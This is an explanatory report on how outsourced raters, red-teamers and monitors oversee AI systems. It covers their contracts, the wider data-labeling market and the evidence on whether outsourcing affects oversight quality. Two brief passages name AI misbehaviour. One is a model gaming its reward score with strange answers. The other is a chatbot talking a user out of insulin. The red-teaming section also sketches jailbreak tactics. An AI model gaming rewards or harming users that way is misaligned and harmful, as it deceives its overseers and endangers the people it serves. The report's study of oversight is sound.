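# Outsourced labor and the quality of human oversight in AI development

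## Who labels, tests and watches AI systems, and on what contracts

Human oversight of an AI system means people judging, testing and watching it so that someone can find and correct its faults. The companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, need a great deal of it. People write example answers for a model, compare its attempts, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and review its responses to users. The developer's own staff do some of this. Much of the rest goes to outsourced workers, meaning anyone who does oversight work for a developer without being its employee. They include the staff of a contracting firm in Dublin, a lawyer who does a few hours of project work in the evening, and an engineering graduate in Cairo who is paid by the task.

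People disagree about whether this arrangement makes oversight worse. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the work involves and who answers to whom, because "contractor" covers people in very different positions.

### Labeling, red-teaming and monitoring

An annotator, or rater, labels data or scores a model's outputs. For a self-driving car, this can mean drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs. For a chatbot, it usually means reading two answers and choosing the better one, or marking one answer against a list of requirements. Human feedback means the ratings, rankings and written answers that developers use in training.

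凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a fairly typical current job. A writer called Katya (a pseudonym) joined a project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers referred only to "the client".

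Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. A red-teamer might pose as a nurse to get dangerous dosing advice, break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or switch languages halfway through. Red-teamers record what worked, and the developer can turn that record into new training examples or delay a release because of it. Unlike a rater, who is shown the possible fault, a red-teamer has to think of it first, so the range of people doing the work matters a good deal.

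Monitoring means reviewing what a system does in use and escalating anything that looks wrong to someone with the authority to act. Reviewers may read a random sample of conversations or only those that an automatic filter has flagged. Monitoring can overlap with rating. On her second Mercor project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English, on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. She was only rating if her scores just went into a training set, but she was also monitoring if a disturbing conversation would have reached someone at the developer.

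### How one rating reaches the model

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The model produces two answers, A and B. A rater reads both, consults the guidelines and clicks on A. This adds one row to a dataset, containing the question, the two answers and the rater's choice.

The developer then trains a second model on these rows. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The usual formula for linking the numbers to the clicks comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

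Probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50 percent chance that the rater chooses A. If it gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the chance is 73 percent. For each row, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty over all the rows as small as possible. The trained model can then estimate which answer a rater would choose, even between answers that no person has read.

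In the last step, the main model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers generally subtract a penalty from the score if the main model drifts too far from its starting version. Without this penalty, the main model tends to produce strange answers that score well but read badly.

Random mistakes do limited damage. One careless click on B, among many clicks on A, shifts the reward model's estimate slightly. But if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model picks up that preference, and the main model then trains toward it. This is called correlated error. Because many annotators make the same mistake, adding more annotators does not remove it.

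According to the feature that 凤凰网 translated, worries like these changed what developers buy. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars hiring professionals to write tests in the form of rubrics, which are lists of criteria like Katya's. A grader, often another AI model, checks each answer against the list, and the total replaces the reward model's score. One expert's list, or even one bad line in it, can steer thousands of training answers.

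虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November survey of the Chinese and American data industry, describes a further shift in demand, from labels to whole tasks, simulated software environments where a model can act, and verifiers, which are programs that check whether the model succeeded. People still do the judging, but earlier, when they decide what the verifier will count as success.

### Five employment arrangements

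An employment arrangement is the legal and practical relationship between a worker and a developer. The table describes the typical form of five common arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who hires | Who trains | Who pays | Who supervises | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct employee | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within employment law |
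| Agency temp | Staffing agency | Mostly the developer | Agency, out of the developer's fee | Developer | Developer ends the assignment; agency ends the job |
| Vendor employee | Vendor | Vendor, from the developer's guidelines | Vendor | Vendor's team leaders | Vendor; developer can cancel the contract |
| Expert contractor | Expert marketplace | Marketplace, often briefly | Marketplace, by the hour or project | Marketplace's project managers and software | Marketplace, at short notice; developer can stop the project |
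| Crowdworker | Nobody; the worker signs up | Written instructions and entry tests | Platform, per accepted task | Software, and the client's verdict on each task | Platform closes the account; client stops posting tasks |

Some direct employees also label data. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reported that Meta had drafted elite engineers into labeling and that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt over it.

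The vendor in the third row is often an annotation company, which recruits, trains and manages annotators and checks their work before delivery. These checks, called quality assurance, are second reviews, test items with known answers, and scores for how often annotators agree. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 study by Silva for SOMO, a Dutch research organization that investigates multinational companies, gives an example of vendor employment. Workers at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. Unlike these employees, crowdworkers cannot bargain over redundancy terms, because they have no job to be made redundant from.

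Expert marketplaces such as Mercor place professionals on short AI-training projects as independent contractors, and this work can start and end abruptly. One contractor, Katya, was questioned about her résumé by an AI interviewer named Melvin. Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer came with an onboarding call at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing.

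A crowd platform is a website where self-selected workers are paid by the piece for small tasks. Even there, more than one company can stand between the worker and the developer. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred Egyptian platform workers and found that most had used UHRS, a platform owned by Microsoft. Workers reach UHRS through outside vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. One respondent said Clickworker held their earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal.

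The categories overlap. Silva files Mercor under crowd platforms, but it interviews applicants and recruits professionals, so it fits the fourth row better. Appen is an outsourcing company in Silva's study and a platform in the Egyptian one. Agency temps are the hardest group to find because Silva sorts intermediaries into outsourcing companies and crowd platforms, with no separate class for staffing agencies.

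### Outsourced, temporary and low-paid

People who argue about this workforce tend to conflate outsourced, temporary and low-paid work. "Outsourced" describes who the employer is, and "temporary" describes how long the work lasts. The three often occur together, but a job can be one without being the others.

The Egyptian crowdworkers fit the common picture on all three counts. They earned an average of $1.22 an hour, and when Raymond and colleagues grouped them by how much their income had varied over three months, the group with extreme swings was the largest. Despite the low pay, 60 percent held a bachelor of science or a technical degree. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An attorney who takes that offer through a marketplace is outsourced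 and temporary but earns more than many of the developer's own staff. A vendor's employee may be outsourced but permanent. Meta's drafted engineers were neither outsourced nor low-paid, but they apparently did not want the assignment, and no contract category records that problem.

The right remedy depends on what causes bad ratings. If the cause is low pay, a developer can pay more and leave the contracts alone. If workers leave before they have learned the guidelines, longer contracts would help, whether the developer keeps the vendor or hires the workers directly. There is a case for bringing the work in-house only if ratings suffer because the workers are employed by another company.

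### What counts as good oversight

Accuracy and coverage are two of the four parts of oversight quality, and a workforce can be strong on one part and weak on another. Accuracy is whether each judgment is right. If a chatbot answers questions about medicines, for instance, an accurate rater prefers the correct answer about drug interactions. Coverage is how many kinds of fault the workers can catch between them. A thousand careful raters who read only English will miss the chatbot's errors in Vietnamese.

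Honesty is whether workers record judgments they actually made. A rater who clicks without reading is not being honest in this sense, but will still be right about half the time when there are two answers to choose from. Escalation is whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. A rater may notice that a chatbot has talked a user out of taking insulin, but have no way to report it except a score from one to five.

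Agreement scores, which are common in quality assurance, mainly measure accuracy, and they do so imperfectly because annotators who share a mistake agree with each other. They do not measure coverage or escalation. An employment arrangement could also improve some of the four parts while weakening others. Hiring outside pharmacists for a month would probably widen coverage, but they might not know whom to call at the developer.

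### The market in 2025 and 2026

Silva counted at least 30 intermediary companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though much of the labor is in poorer countries. The count is based on press reports, union statements and company publications, so it is best read as a minimum. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling.

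Vendors depend on their clients far more than the clients depend on them. By Silva's figures, a single customer can account for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for roughly 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it aimed to improve efficiency and that the work would go to new suppliers.

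Estimates of the market's total size deserve some suspicion. Silva cites a market intelligence firm's forecast of $10.2 billion in yearly revenue by 2034. Mercor alone had revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion by June 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by the news site The Information on the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The forecast is either far too low or covers a narrower business.

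Some of the industry's revenue pays for work other than oversight. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how a user behaved in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of office work. The people in these recordings are showing a model how to do something, not checking what it did.

Head counts are easier to establish for the expert marketplaces. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives the same number of contractors and says Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or about three hours' pay at the $45 rate that first attracted Katya, which is consistent with the "part-time contracts" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described in Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Crowd platforms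 advertise much larger numbers. Amazon offers its cloud customers a workforce of over 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk, the crowd platform it launched in 2005, but that figure counts everyone available, whether or not they are working.

Expert work has grown alongside simple work without replacing it. Axios' *New gig alert* noted in late 2025 that Uber was letting drivers do simple AI tasks between rides, while OpenAI was reportedly using former investment bankers to teach its models entry-level Wall Street work.

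### Scale AI loses its customers

A data-labeling company can quickly lose customers when its ownership changes. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then the best-known company in the field, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had revenue of $870 million in 2024. About $150 million of that came from Google, its largest customer, which had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the deal, Google was preparing to leave, according to a Reuters story carried by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were also pulling back.

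Their reason was fear that Meta would now learn their plans, since customers often gave Scale proprietary data and unreleased prototypes to work on. Reuters' sources did not mention bad labels. OpenAI had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal, and a spokesperson said it needed more specialized expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

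In July 2025, soon after Meta's investment, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Scale told SOMO that there was no evidence linking the investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. A year later, Francis deSouza from Google Cloud became its chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read the appointment as a turn toward business customers. In December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that refines models for the leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so their 2025 break with Scale may have been less complete than the first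 reports suggested.

Reuters' sources said that the structure of data-labeling contracts would let Google move its work quickly. That speed may be the important detail for oversight, because a developer that changes vendors quickly keeps its written guidelines but loses whatever the old raters had learned about applying them.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters at the time that many AI labs now wanted in-house labelers to keep their data secure. Foody had a stake in this, since Mercor sold recruiting technology and competed with Scale. Some developers may have hired in-house labelers, but Mercor's revenue a year later suggests that much of the displaced work went to other vendors. Those vendors also carry security risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

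### What developers disclose

Developers publish very little about who labels, tests and watches their AI systems, or on what contracts. Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used, according to Silva. Anthropic has disclosed more, though its account has gaps. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on their openness, giving one point for each question a company answers adequately. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the Claude 4 models of 2025, awards the point for disclosing how Anthropic acquires data, a list that includes "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Anthropic also states that workers on outside platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

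Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic zeros on three more detailed questions about its data labor. The first was who produces the data. Anthropic said that its human-generated data came from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", but declined to name the vendors on competitive grounds. The second was what instructions the vendors receive. Anthropic did not provide its current instructions, and CRFM could not tell whether those published in its earlier research were still in use. The third was workers' pay, location and protections, although CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic had published a good deal on protections, including wellbeing standards that its crowd-work vendors must meet.

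A zero here means that information is missing and is not evidence that the work is poor. Outsiders cannot learn what share of Claude's ratings came from Anthropic's own staff, or compare the quality of those ratings with the vendors'. The standards that are public mostly cover things other than quality. Anthropic's concern the welfare of workers. Amazon says that the labeling vendors in its cloud marketplace have been screened and provide "high-quality reviews", but the checks Silva found in its promotional material cover cybersecurity, technology controls and whether the vendor's employees have signed non-disclosure agreements.

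## Four views on whether outsourcing weakens oversight

Little has been published about this workforce, so people base their arguments on the part of it they can see. Raters see the task queue and the timer, vendors see their error rates, and AI researchers see the finished dataset. They have reached four different views on whether outsourcing weakens oversight.

Worker organizations and labor sociologists tend to hold the insecurity view, that insecure, distant work worsens people's judgment and discourages them from passing on warnings. Annotation researchers and vendors more often hold the management view, that quality depends on instructions, training and checking, not on the type of contract. The outsider view is that outsourcing improves oversight because outsiders bring expertise, variety and independence. The automation view is that AI raters are replacing contractors, so the question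 matters less each year.

Few people hold only one of these views. Edwin Chen, who founded the annotation company Surge AI, has made arguments that fit three of them.

### Insecure work and silent workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, presents American workers' case for the insecurity view at length. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers, interviewed 15 of them, and concluded that workers' lack of control over their work leads to "higher-risk AI systems". They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The interviews are more useful for understanding the argument than for judging how common the problems are.

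The argument starts with the "average estimated time" in which vendors often expect raters to finish each task. One rater at Telus, a Google vendor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A salaried employee might also skim the video, but would not lose money by watching all of it.

The next premise is that distance deprives workers of context. A rater who does not know what a model is for can't easily tell which of its mistakes matter. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) describes Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), employees of an outsourcing firm in Argentina said they would do better work if they knew more about the clients' products.

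Miceli and Posada also supply the premise that most directly connects insecurity to bad labels. They studied the Argentine firm and three platforms in Venezuela, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. To score workers' accuracy, the platforms showed a worker the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam, compared answers with labels they already had, and compared workers with each other, taking the most common answer as correct. A low score could get a worker banned, so workers shared guides to help each other match the majority answer.

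Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority is likely to produce correlated errors. If most raters make the same mistake, the platform marks the one who gets it right as inaccurate. A rater with savings and a permanent job might object, but one who needs the next payment will probably learn to go along with the others. Managers at annotation companies exert similar pressure. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) asked people at such companies what quality meant, and most said in one way or another that it meant doing what the client expects.

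The last premise concerns warnings from workers, who often notice faults that the client has missed. One client's instructions for labeling road scenes had no label for people sleeping or lying in the street. But Miceli and Posada argue that workers who risk a ban are less likely to question instructions. One Venezuelan worker's account disappeared without explanation, and he never asked the platform why because he believed that asking questions in its chat channel also led to bans.

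Vendor employees can have similar fears. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) quotes a Kenyan worker at Sama, the vendor whose staff helped train the AI in the glasses. She said the company looked for the source of the leak after the newspaper's report, and she remembered hearing, "If we find you, we are going to deal with you." Neither Sama nor Meta responded to Arends.

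Some people who hold this view think the silence can be fixed without ending outsourcing. Miceli and Posada found that one of the three platforms they studied invited comments from workers, and they recommend that other platforms do the same. A Thomson Reuters article calls for "joint buyer-supplier escalation paths", so that a complaint made to a vendor can also reach the vendor's client. The article is about labor grievances, but workers could also use such paths to warn about a model.

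### The lead-firm boundary

If insecurity is the problem, an obvious remedy is to turn independent contractors into employees. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, argue that this would miss most of the problem. They compared data workers in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, and their argument has four steps:

1. AI producers, the "lead firms", keep highly paid work such as engineering inside the company and buy data work from outside.
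2. The outside workers add to the lead firm's profits. They have no claim on those profits, however, because they do not work for it and cannot bargain with it.
3. Vendors and individual workers compete for the lead firm's business, which pushes pay down, while the lead firm still sets the standards they must meet.
4. Pay and conditions therefore get worse at the boundary of the lead firm, even for people with the same skills. What legal status someone has outside the boundary matters much less.

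Their main example is Madagascar, where data workers have employment contracts, offices and colleagues, and would count as vendor employees. But their contracts are often short, payments arrive late, and wages lag behind inflation, because the vendors are poor and depend on foreign clients. In a later article, *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) says the older debate about whether platforms misclassify their workers is too narrow to explain such cases.

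Silva reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the lead firms. Large technology companies affect conditions at their vendors by pressing for low prices, setting tight deadlines and moving contracts between vendors. Appen, which lost its Google contract in 2024, told SOMO that its biggest customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities". Joan Kinyua, the president of Kenya's Data Labelers' Association, told Arends what she would expect from working directly for Meta: "I'm going to be paid well. I am going to be protected".

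If the argument is right, a developer gains little by moving its ratings from a crowd platform to a vendor with proper employment contracts. It would have to hire the workers itself or take responsibility for them as outsourced workers. Tubaro and colleagues favor the latter. They suggest adapting to AI a French law that makes large companies answerable for labor rights along their whole supply chain.

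This argument explains why people outside the lead firm have worse conditions, but a conclusion about oversight also requires showing that worse conditions lead to worse judgments. Tubaro and colleagues offer one possible link. A platform had limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. The researchers attributed the quality problems to power cuts, slow internet and old computers. A developer's own employee would have had a working computer, so in this case the cost-cutting that comes with outsourcing may have damaged the work without making anyone less careful or less honest.

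They also think that stability matters for some tasks, even outside the lead firm. Marketplaces suit generating training data, where buyers want variety and volume. Stable teams suit checking a system's output, which they call verification, because this work needs accuracy, cooperation and sometimes access to confidential information. Tubaro classes red-teaming as verification, which would make a marketplace a poor place to find red-teamers. This is nearly the opposite of what the outsider view recommends.

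### Instructions, training and checking

Diebold (2022), in *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*, reports that Chen's company, Surge, took 1,000 comments from GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments labeled by emotion, and judged that 30 percent of the labels were wrong. For example, "*aggressively tells friend I love them*" had the label "anger". Chen suspected that the labelers did not understand English slang. The exact figure deserves some caution because Surge sells labeling and its own team decided what counted as an error, but the "anger" label is hard to defend.

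Chen claimed more broadly that even the largest technology companies lack good tools for this work, and that a small labeling project inside one of them could take months to start. People who hold the management view generalize from cases like this, arguing that most bad labels have ordinary causes, such as vague instructions, awkward software, or raters who do not suit the task. They argue that a buyer can fix these problems under any contract, and can catch workers who are still careless or dishonest by checking their work. On this view, the employment arrangement matters only where it makes these fixes or checks harder.

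Chen compared the checking to filtering email spam, a contest between people who try to slip bad work through and software that learns to flag it. *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, from Lenny's Newsletter, reports that Surge passed $1 billion in revenue with fewer than 100 employees and credits an obsession with quality. The revenue suggests that buyers thought the data was good, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, since buyers who could not detect bad labels would also have paid.

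Academic annotation researchers tend to stress instructions more than spam filters. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), for example, treats clear instructions with example pictures as essential to large-scale annotation. Instructions may also be more useful, since Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues found in *Quality Assured* (2024) that improving them helped more than annotation companies' internal checks.

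Vendors can also address workers' silence by giving them ways to raise concerns. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of human preferences, reports that Scale AI offered the dataset's annotators round-the-clock support, moderated discussion channels and a "speak up" hotline for anonymous reports. Scale's support team reviews the concerns that workers submit, but it would still have to pass any warning about the model itself on to the developer.

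Some workers agree with the management view about causes. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that poor instructions caused perhaps 75 percent of bad work. The disagreement is over whether anyone will hear about the bad instructions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that managers often see annotators as adversaries who may try to game the system, and recommends learning from workers' errors and disagreements instead. A spam filter cannot easily distinguish a cheat from a careful worker who has spotted a flaw in the guidelines, because both give answers the buyer did not expect.

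### The 2022 plan for a human-data organization

In 2022, two recent graduates considered founding an organization to supply custom human data to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had listed the idea among projects it wanted to see. The reasoning was that alignment experiments need unusually careful raters, and commercial vendors might not understand the research well enough to provide them.

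The pair spent about half the summer on the idea and interviewed around 15 alignment researchers. Collecting human data took a lot of effort, and one person at OpenAI estimated that it was 60 percent of the work on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. But the pair concluded that most of the difficulty came from working with people, who are slower and messier than code, rather than from bad vendors. Researchers who had used Surge were mostly happy with it. Several labs had in-house data teams or were building them, and no lab showed the urgent demand that a new organization would need. The pair dropped the plan, and the Future Fund took the idea off its list.

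This is good support for the management view, because these customers had strong reasons to care about quality and were largely content with outsourced workers. But people at OpenAI wished that someone at Surge had understood their project better, and found it hard to get highly competent workers for consistent hours. Improving quality further required their own time, which money could not replace. A researcher who had not yet used Surge said that their team would pay about three times as much for much better feedback.

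The pair were also asking whether there was room for another vendor, not whether employees would have done the work better. And the tasks were simpler than many of today's. In one Surge project, workers judged whether someone in a short text got injured. Writing a rubric for a legal brief leaves far more room for errors that a client would not notice.

### What outsiders bring

The outsider view is that outsourcing can broaden oversight, because a developer's own staff are likely to share languages, schooling and assumptions about how its product works. Du and Okolo criticize how vendors treat workers but argue that those workers' local knowledge can improve AI models. They cite Sheng, a form of Swahili spoken in Kenya, as an example of a changing language that automated moderation handles badly. A rater in Nairobi could catch errors in Sheng that engineers in California would miss.

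Employees of AI developers have begun to say similar things. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI practitioners, describes growing awareness that diverse annotators make datasets fairer and more representative. Chen made a commercial version of this argument, telling Diebold that because people disagree about what counts as toxic speech, a dataset should reflect the range of their opinions rather than lean toward one political or demographic group.

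The second premise is that developers need experts they could not keep busy as permanent staff. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* argued that AI labs need training tasks from across the economy. The speaker said their network of experts had supplied 2.5 million hours in one quarter. That is equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time. A developer could hire that many people, but it would struggle to keep a tax lawyer, a pharmacist and a bridge engineer busy all year. The pair who dropped the 2022 plan expected the same difficulty with permanent jobs, since demand varies and different projects need different people.

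The kind of outside worker in demand may be changing. According to Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, Prolific, which recruits people for studies and AI training, is betting that personality and cultural understanding will become scarcer than academic credentials, a change it would profit from.

Independence, the third premise, matters most for red-teaming. An employee who reports a serious fault a week before a launch makes trouble for colleagues and may lose a bonus. An outsider has no product to protect, which is also why companies usually have outside auditors check their accounts. But outsiders are only independent if they can afford to lose the client. A contractor whom the developer can drop without notice may be less free to report bad news than an employee with a notice period. An academic who takes no money from the developer is freer than either,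 but usually sees less of the system.

The variety in outsiders' views can also be lost during data collection. On the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, workers chose from fixed labels and could not suggest others. If the platform scores workers against the majority, the Nairobi rater's different answer counts as a mistake. A developer benefits from variety only if it asks questions that allow for disagreement and keeps the minority answers.

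Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, accept the premise about expertise but reject outsourcing. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds software environments for training AI. They argue that experts' knowledge is now the bottleneck to progress, but that even highly skilled contractors lack "sustained context" if they work only sporadically. Designing a good environment takes months of continuous attention, so they want "full-time contributors, not contractors". Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, but the point about context stands regardless, and it means that a developer who needs outside experts could hire them as employees.

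### Whether AI raters make the question fade

An AI rater is a model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. The automation view holds that AI raters cost less than people, can judge far more outputs, and improve with each generation of models, while human raters stay about the same. On this view, developers will therefore give AI raters a growing share of the work, and how the remaining human raters are employed will matter less as their share shrinks.

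Chen described the early stages of this to Diebold in 2022. Surge let customers' models take over more of the labeling as they improved, so costs no longer rose in step with the amount of data. Besiroglu and colleagues support another part of the view, arguing that simple labeling by low-paid workers belongs to an earlier stage of AI and that models now learn best by attempting tasks in software environments and seeing the results. Neither Chen nor Besiroglu's group concludes that people will become unnecessary.

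Several people dispute that the work is disappearing. Perrigo (2025) argued in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, that it was too early to dismiss low-paid data work. Brendan Foody of Mercor, quoted in Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?*, expects training AI agents to become a new category of job. Surge was founded on the idea that AI will need human involvement however the research advances, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Mercor and Surge both sell human labor, but Mercor's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that developers are still buying it.

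A larger difficulty is that each worker can have more influence as the workforce shrinks. If a thousand raters each judge a hundred answers, one careless rater affects a thousandth of the data. That share can rise to a tenth if ten people instead write the criteria that an AI rater applies to everything. Outsourced workers already do some of this work. One rater on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating AI tasks that were "about rating AI tasks".

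It has also become harder to separate human ratings from AI ratings. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at the vendor GlobalLogic, said that managers had told raters to ask Google's model Gemini about things they didn't know instead of spending an hour on their own research. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by contrast, both vendors took steps to keep annotators from using language models. *Data Annotation as Measurement* reports that researchers are alarmed that AI annotators could displace human perspectives and make crowdsourced data unusable. A developer that pays for human judgment as a check on its AI raters may therefore be getting a second AI opinion, and its chance of finding out depends partly on what its vendor allows and discloses.

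### Five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Does temporary status itself cause worse outcomes? Temporary workers may do worse because they are new, or because they get the worst jobs. The insecurity view is much stronger if status does harm even after allowing for both. Injury studies have examined this for longer than AI research has.

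2. Do labels differ by employment arrangement? The management view predicts little difference between workers who have the same instructions, training and checks. The lead-firm argument, combined with the premise that poor conditions damage judgment, predicts a large gap between a developer's own staff and everyone else, and smaller gaps among the outsiders.

3. Can a buyer detect poor work? If so, it can correct a bad vendor or leave it, and the contract matters less. If raters share a mistake, or if nobody at the developer knows the right answer, the usual checks may let bad work through under any contract.

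4. Do outsiders find more faults, and do they report them? The outsider view could be right about finding faults while the insecurity view is right about reporting them. A developer would then pay for discoveries that never reached it.

5. Do the alternatives do better? Contractors' faults are a reason to change the arrangement only if direct hiring, better contracts or AI raters would have fewer of them at a cost developers will bear. Meta's drafted engineers, who were inside the lead firm and still revolted against labeling, are a reason not to assume that direct employment would.

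## What injury rates among temporary workers show, and whether they carry over

Researchers have studied injuries among temporary workers for more than 20 years. Injuries are easier to study than AI oversight because they usually leave a record. American employers buy insurance that covers injuries at work, and insurers can identify claims from temps because the legal employer on those claims is a staffing agency.

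These records usually show that temps get hurt more often than permanent workers in similar jobs. If this happens because temps are new, poorly trained or afraid to object, outsourced raters might make worse judgments for the same reasons. This conclusion holds only if temporary work causes the extra injuries and the same causes affect people judging a chatbot's answers as well as people running machines.

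### Claims in Ohio and Washington

Al‐Tarawneh, Wurzelbacher and Bertke (2020), in *Comparative analyses of workers’ compensation claims of injury*, analyzed over 1.3 million claims that Ohio's state insurance system accepted from 2001 to 2013. Employees of temp agencies filed 45,046 of them. The researchers controlled for the year and for insurance class, a category of work such as plastics molding or clerical office work, so they compared machine-shop temps, for example, with permanent workers in machine shops.

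Ohio records payroll but not hours, so the comparison depends on why injured temps earned about half as much per week as injured permanent workers. If they earned less only because they worked fewer hours, temps had 2.29 times the injury rate of permanent workers. If they worked the same hours for lower hourly pay, each dollar of payroll bought about twice as many hours of temp work, and the ratio falls to 1.06. The true ratio is probably between the two.

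Wages in Illinois allow a rough estimate of the ratio. Temps in factory and transportation jobs there earned 72 to 80 percent as much as directly hired workers (Forst and Bonney, 2022, *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing*). If the hourly pay gap was the same in Ohio, the ratio would be between 1.65 and 1.83.

The injured temps in Ohio were younger than the injured permanent workers and much newer to their jobs. Among workers who lost eight or more days, the median age was 37 for temps and 42 for permanent workers. The median time between starting the job and being injured was 55 days for temps and 695 days for permanent workers, although about two in five of these claims lacked a hiring date. Being new to the job may therefore explain much of the gap in injury rates. The researchers could not check this because they did not have the ages and start dates of uninjured workers.

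For injuries with eight or more lost days, the median medical cost was also lower for temps, at $2,434 compared with $3,994 for permanent workers. This is weak evidence that temps' injuries were milder, since the median time away from work was almost the same, at 35 days for temps and 34 for permanent workers. Younger people also generally cost less to treat, which could explain some of the gap if the temps were younger.

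Washington State avoids Ohio's payroll problem because employers there report hours. Foley (2017), in *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers*, used the state's records for 2011 to 2015 and found that temps had 2.01 times permanent workers' rate of lost-workday claims, after adjusting for the kinds of work they did. The table shows the ratio of temps' rate of these claims to permanent workers' rate in each state.

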